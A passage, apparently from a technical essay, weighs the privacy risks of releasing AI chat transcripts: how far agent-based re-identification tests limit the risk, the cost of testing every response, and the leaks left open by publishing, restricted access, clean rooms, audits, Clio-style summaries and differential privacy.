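The last result is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, because at that rate the chance of no successes in 500 independent attempts is (1 − 0.006)⁵⁰⁰, or about 5%. About 60 of the 10,000 users could therefore be identifiable, and each could have their name linked to a diagnosis.

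Twenty tested responses about the same small drug trial provide less evidence than 20 unrelated ones, because the agent may succeed or fail on all of them together.

The company can afford to attack all 10,000 responses instead of only a sample. At $0.50 to $4 per attempt, this would cost $5,000 to $40,000. It would remove the uncertainty from sampling, but not the risk from better agents later.

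**Defences.** Masking is too weak here, and repeated rewriting could make drug names and doses less accurate, which the researchers need. The company could instead remove details about jobs, places and family but keep the medical advice, then repeat all four tests. The diabetes test would probably still fail because the advice about insulin would remain.

The company should let approved researchers read the full transcripts in a secure system that they can't copy from, rather than publish the file. The transcripts would include the prompts, which the researchers need to judge the advice. The researchers would sign an agreement not to identify anyone.

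The company can then publish how many responses were unsafe, using differential privacy for any breakdown by drug or age. It could add a few dozen examples after a person has edited them and an agent has failed to trace them.

If 10,000 transcripts came instead from a lab's own agents working on invented tasks, the lab could probably publish the prompts, reasoning and tool calls after removing credentials, details of unpatched security flaws and any customer data.

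### Leaks that each option leaves open

| Option | The prompt's wording or meaning | Facts about the user | Hidden traces of secrets | The user's identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish full transcripts | Open to everyone | Open to everyone | Open to everyone | Open to everyone, with the user's own words as clues |
| Publish responses only | Meaning often open; exact wording sometimes | Open through cues | Open, especially if many responses share one secret | Partly open; nobody has measured how much |
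| Share full transcripts under restrictions | Open to approved readers | Open to approved readers | Open to approved readers | Open if a reader breaks the rules or someone steals the data |
| Let researchers query a clean room | Closed, unless results quote the text | Open if someone can compare overlapping counts | Mostly closed | Open if a result singles someone out |
| Audit in place | Open to the auditors, and to the public through quotations | Open to the auditors, and to the public through detailed findings | Mostly closed to the public | Open to the auditors, and to the public through distinctive quotations |
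| Publish summaries from a system like Clio | Mostly closed; broad topics remain | Open to someone who plants fake chats | Untested | Mostly closed, but the attacker may already know who the target is |
| Publish summaries with differential privacy for each user | Limited by the privacy budget | Limited by the privacy budget, except for facts true of whole groups | Limited for one user's secrets, but not for a system prompt that all users share | Limited by the privacy budget |
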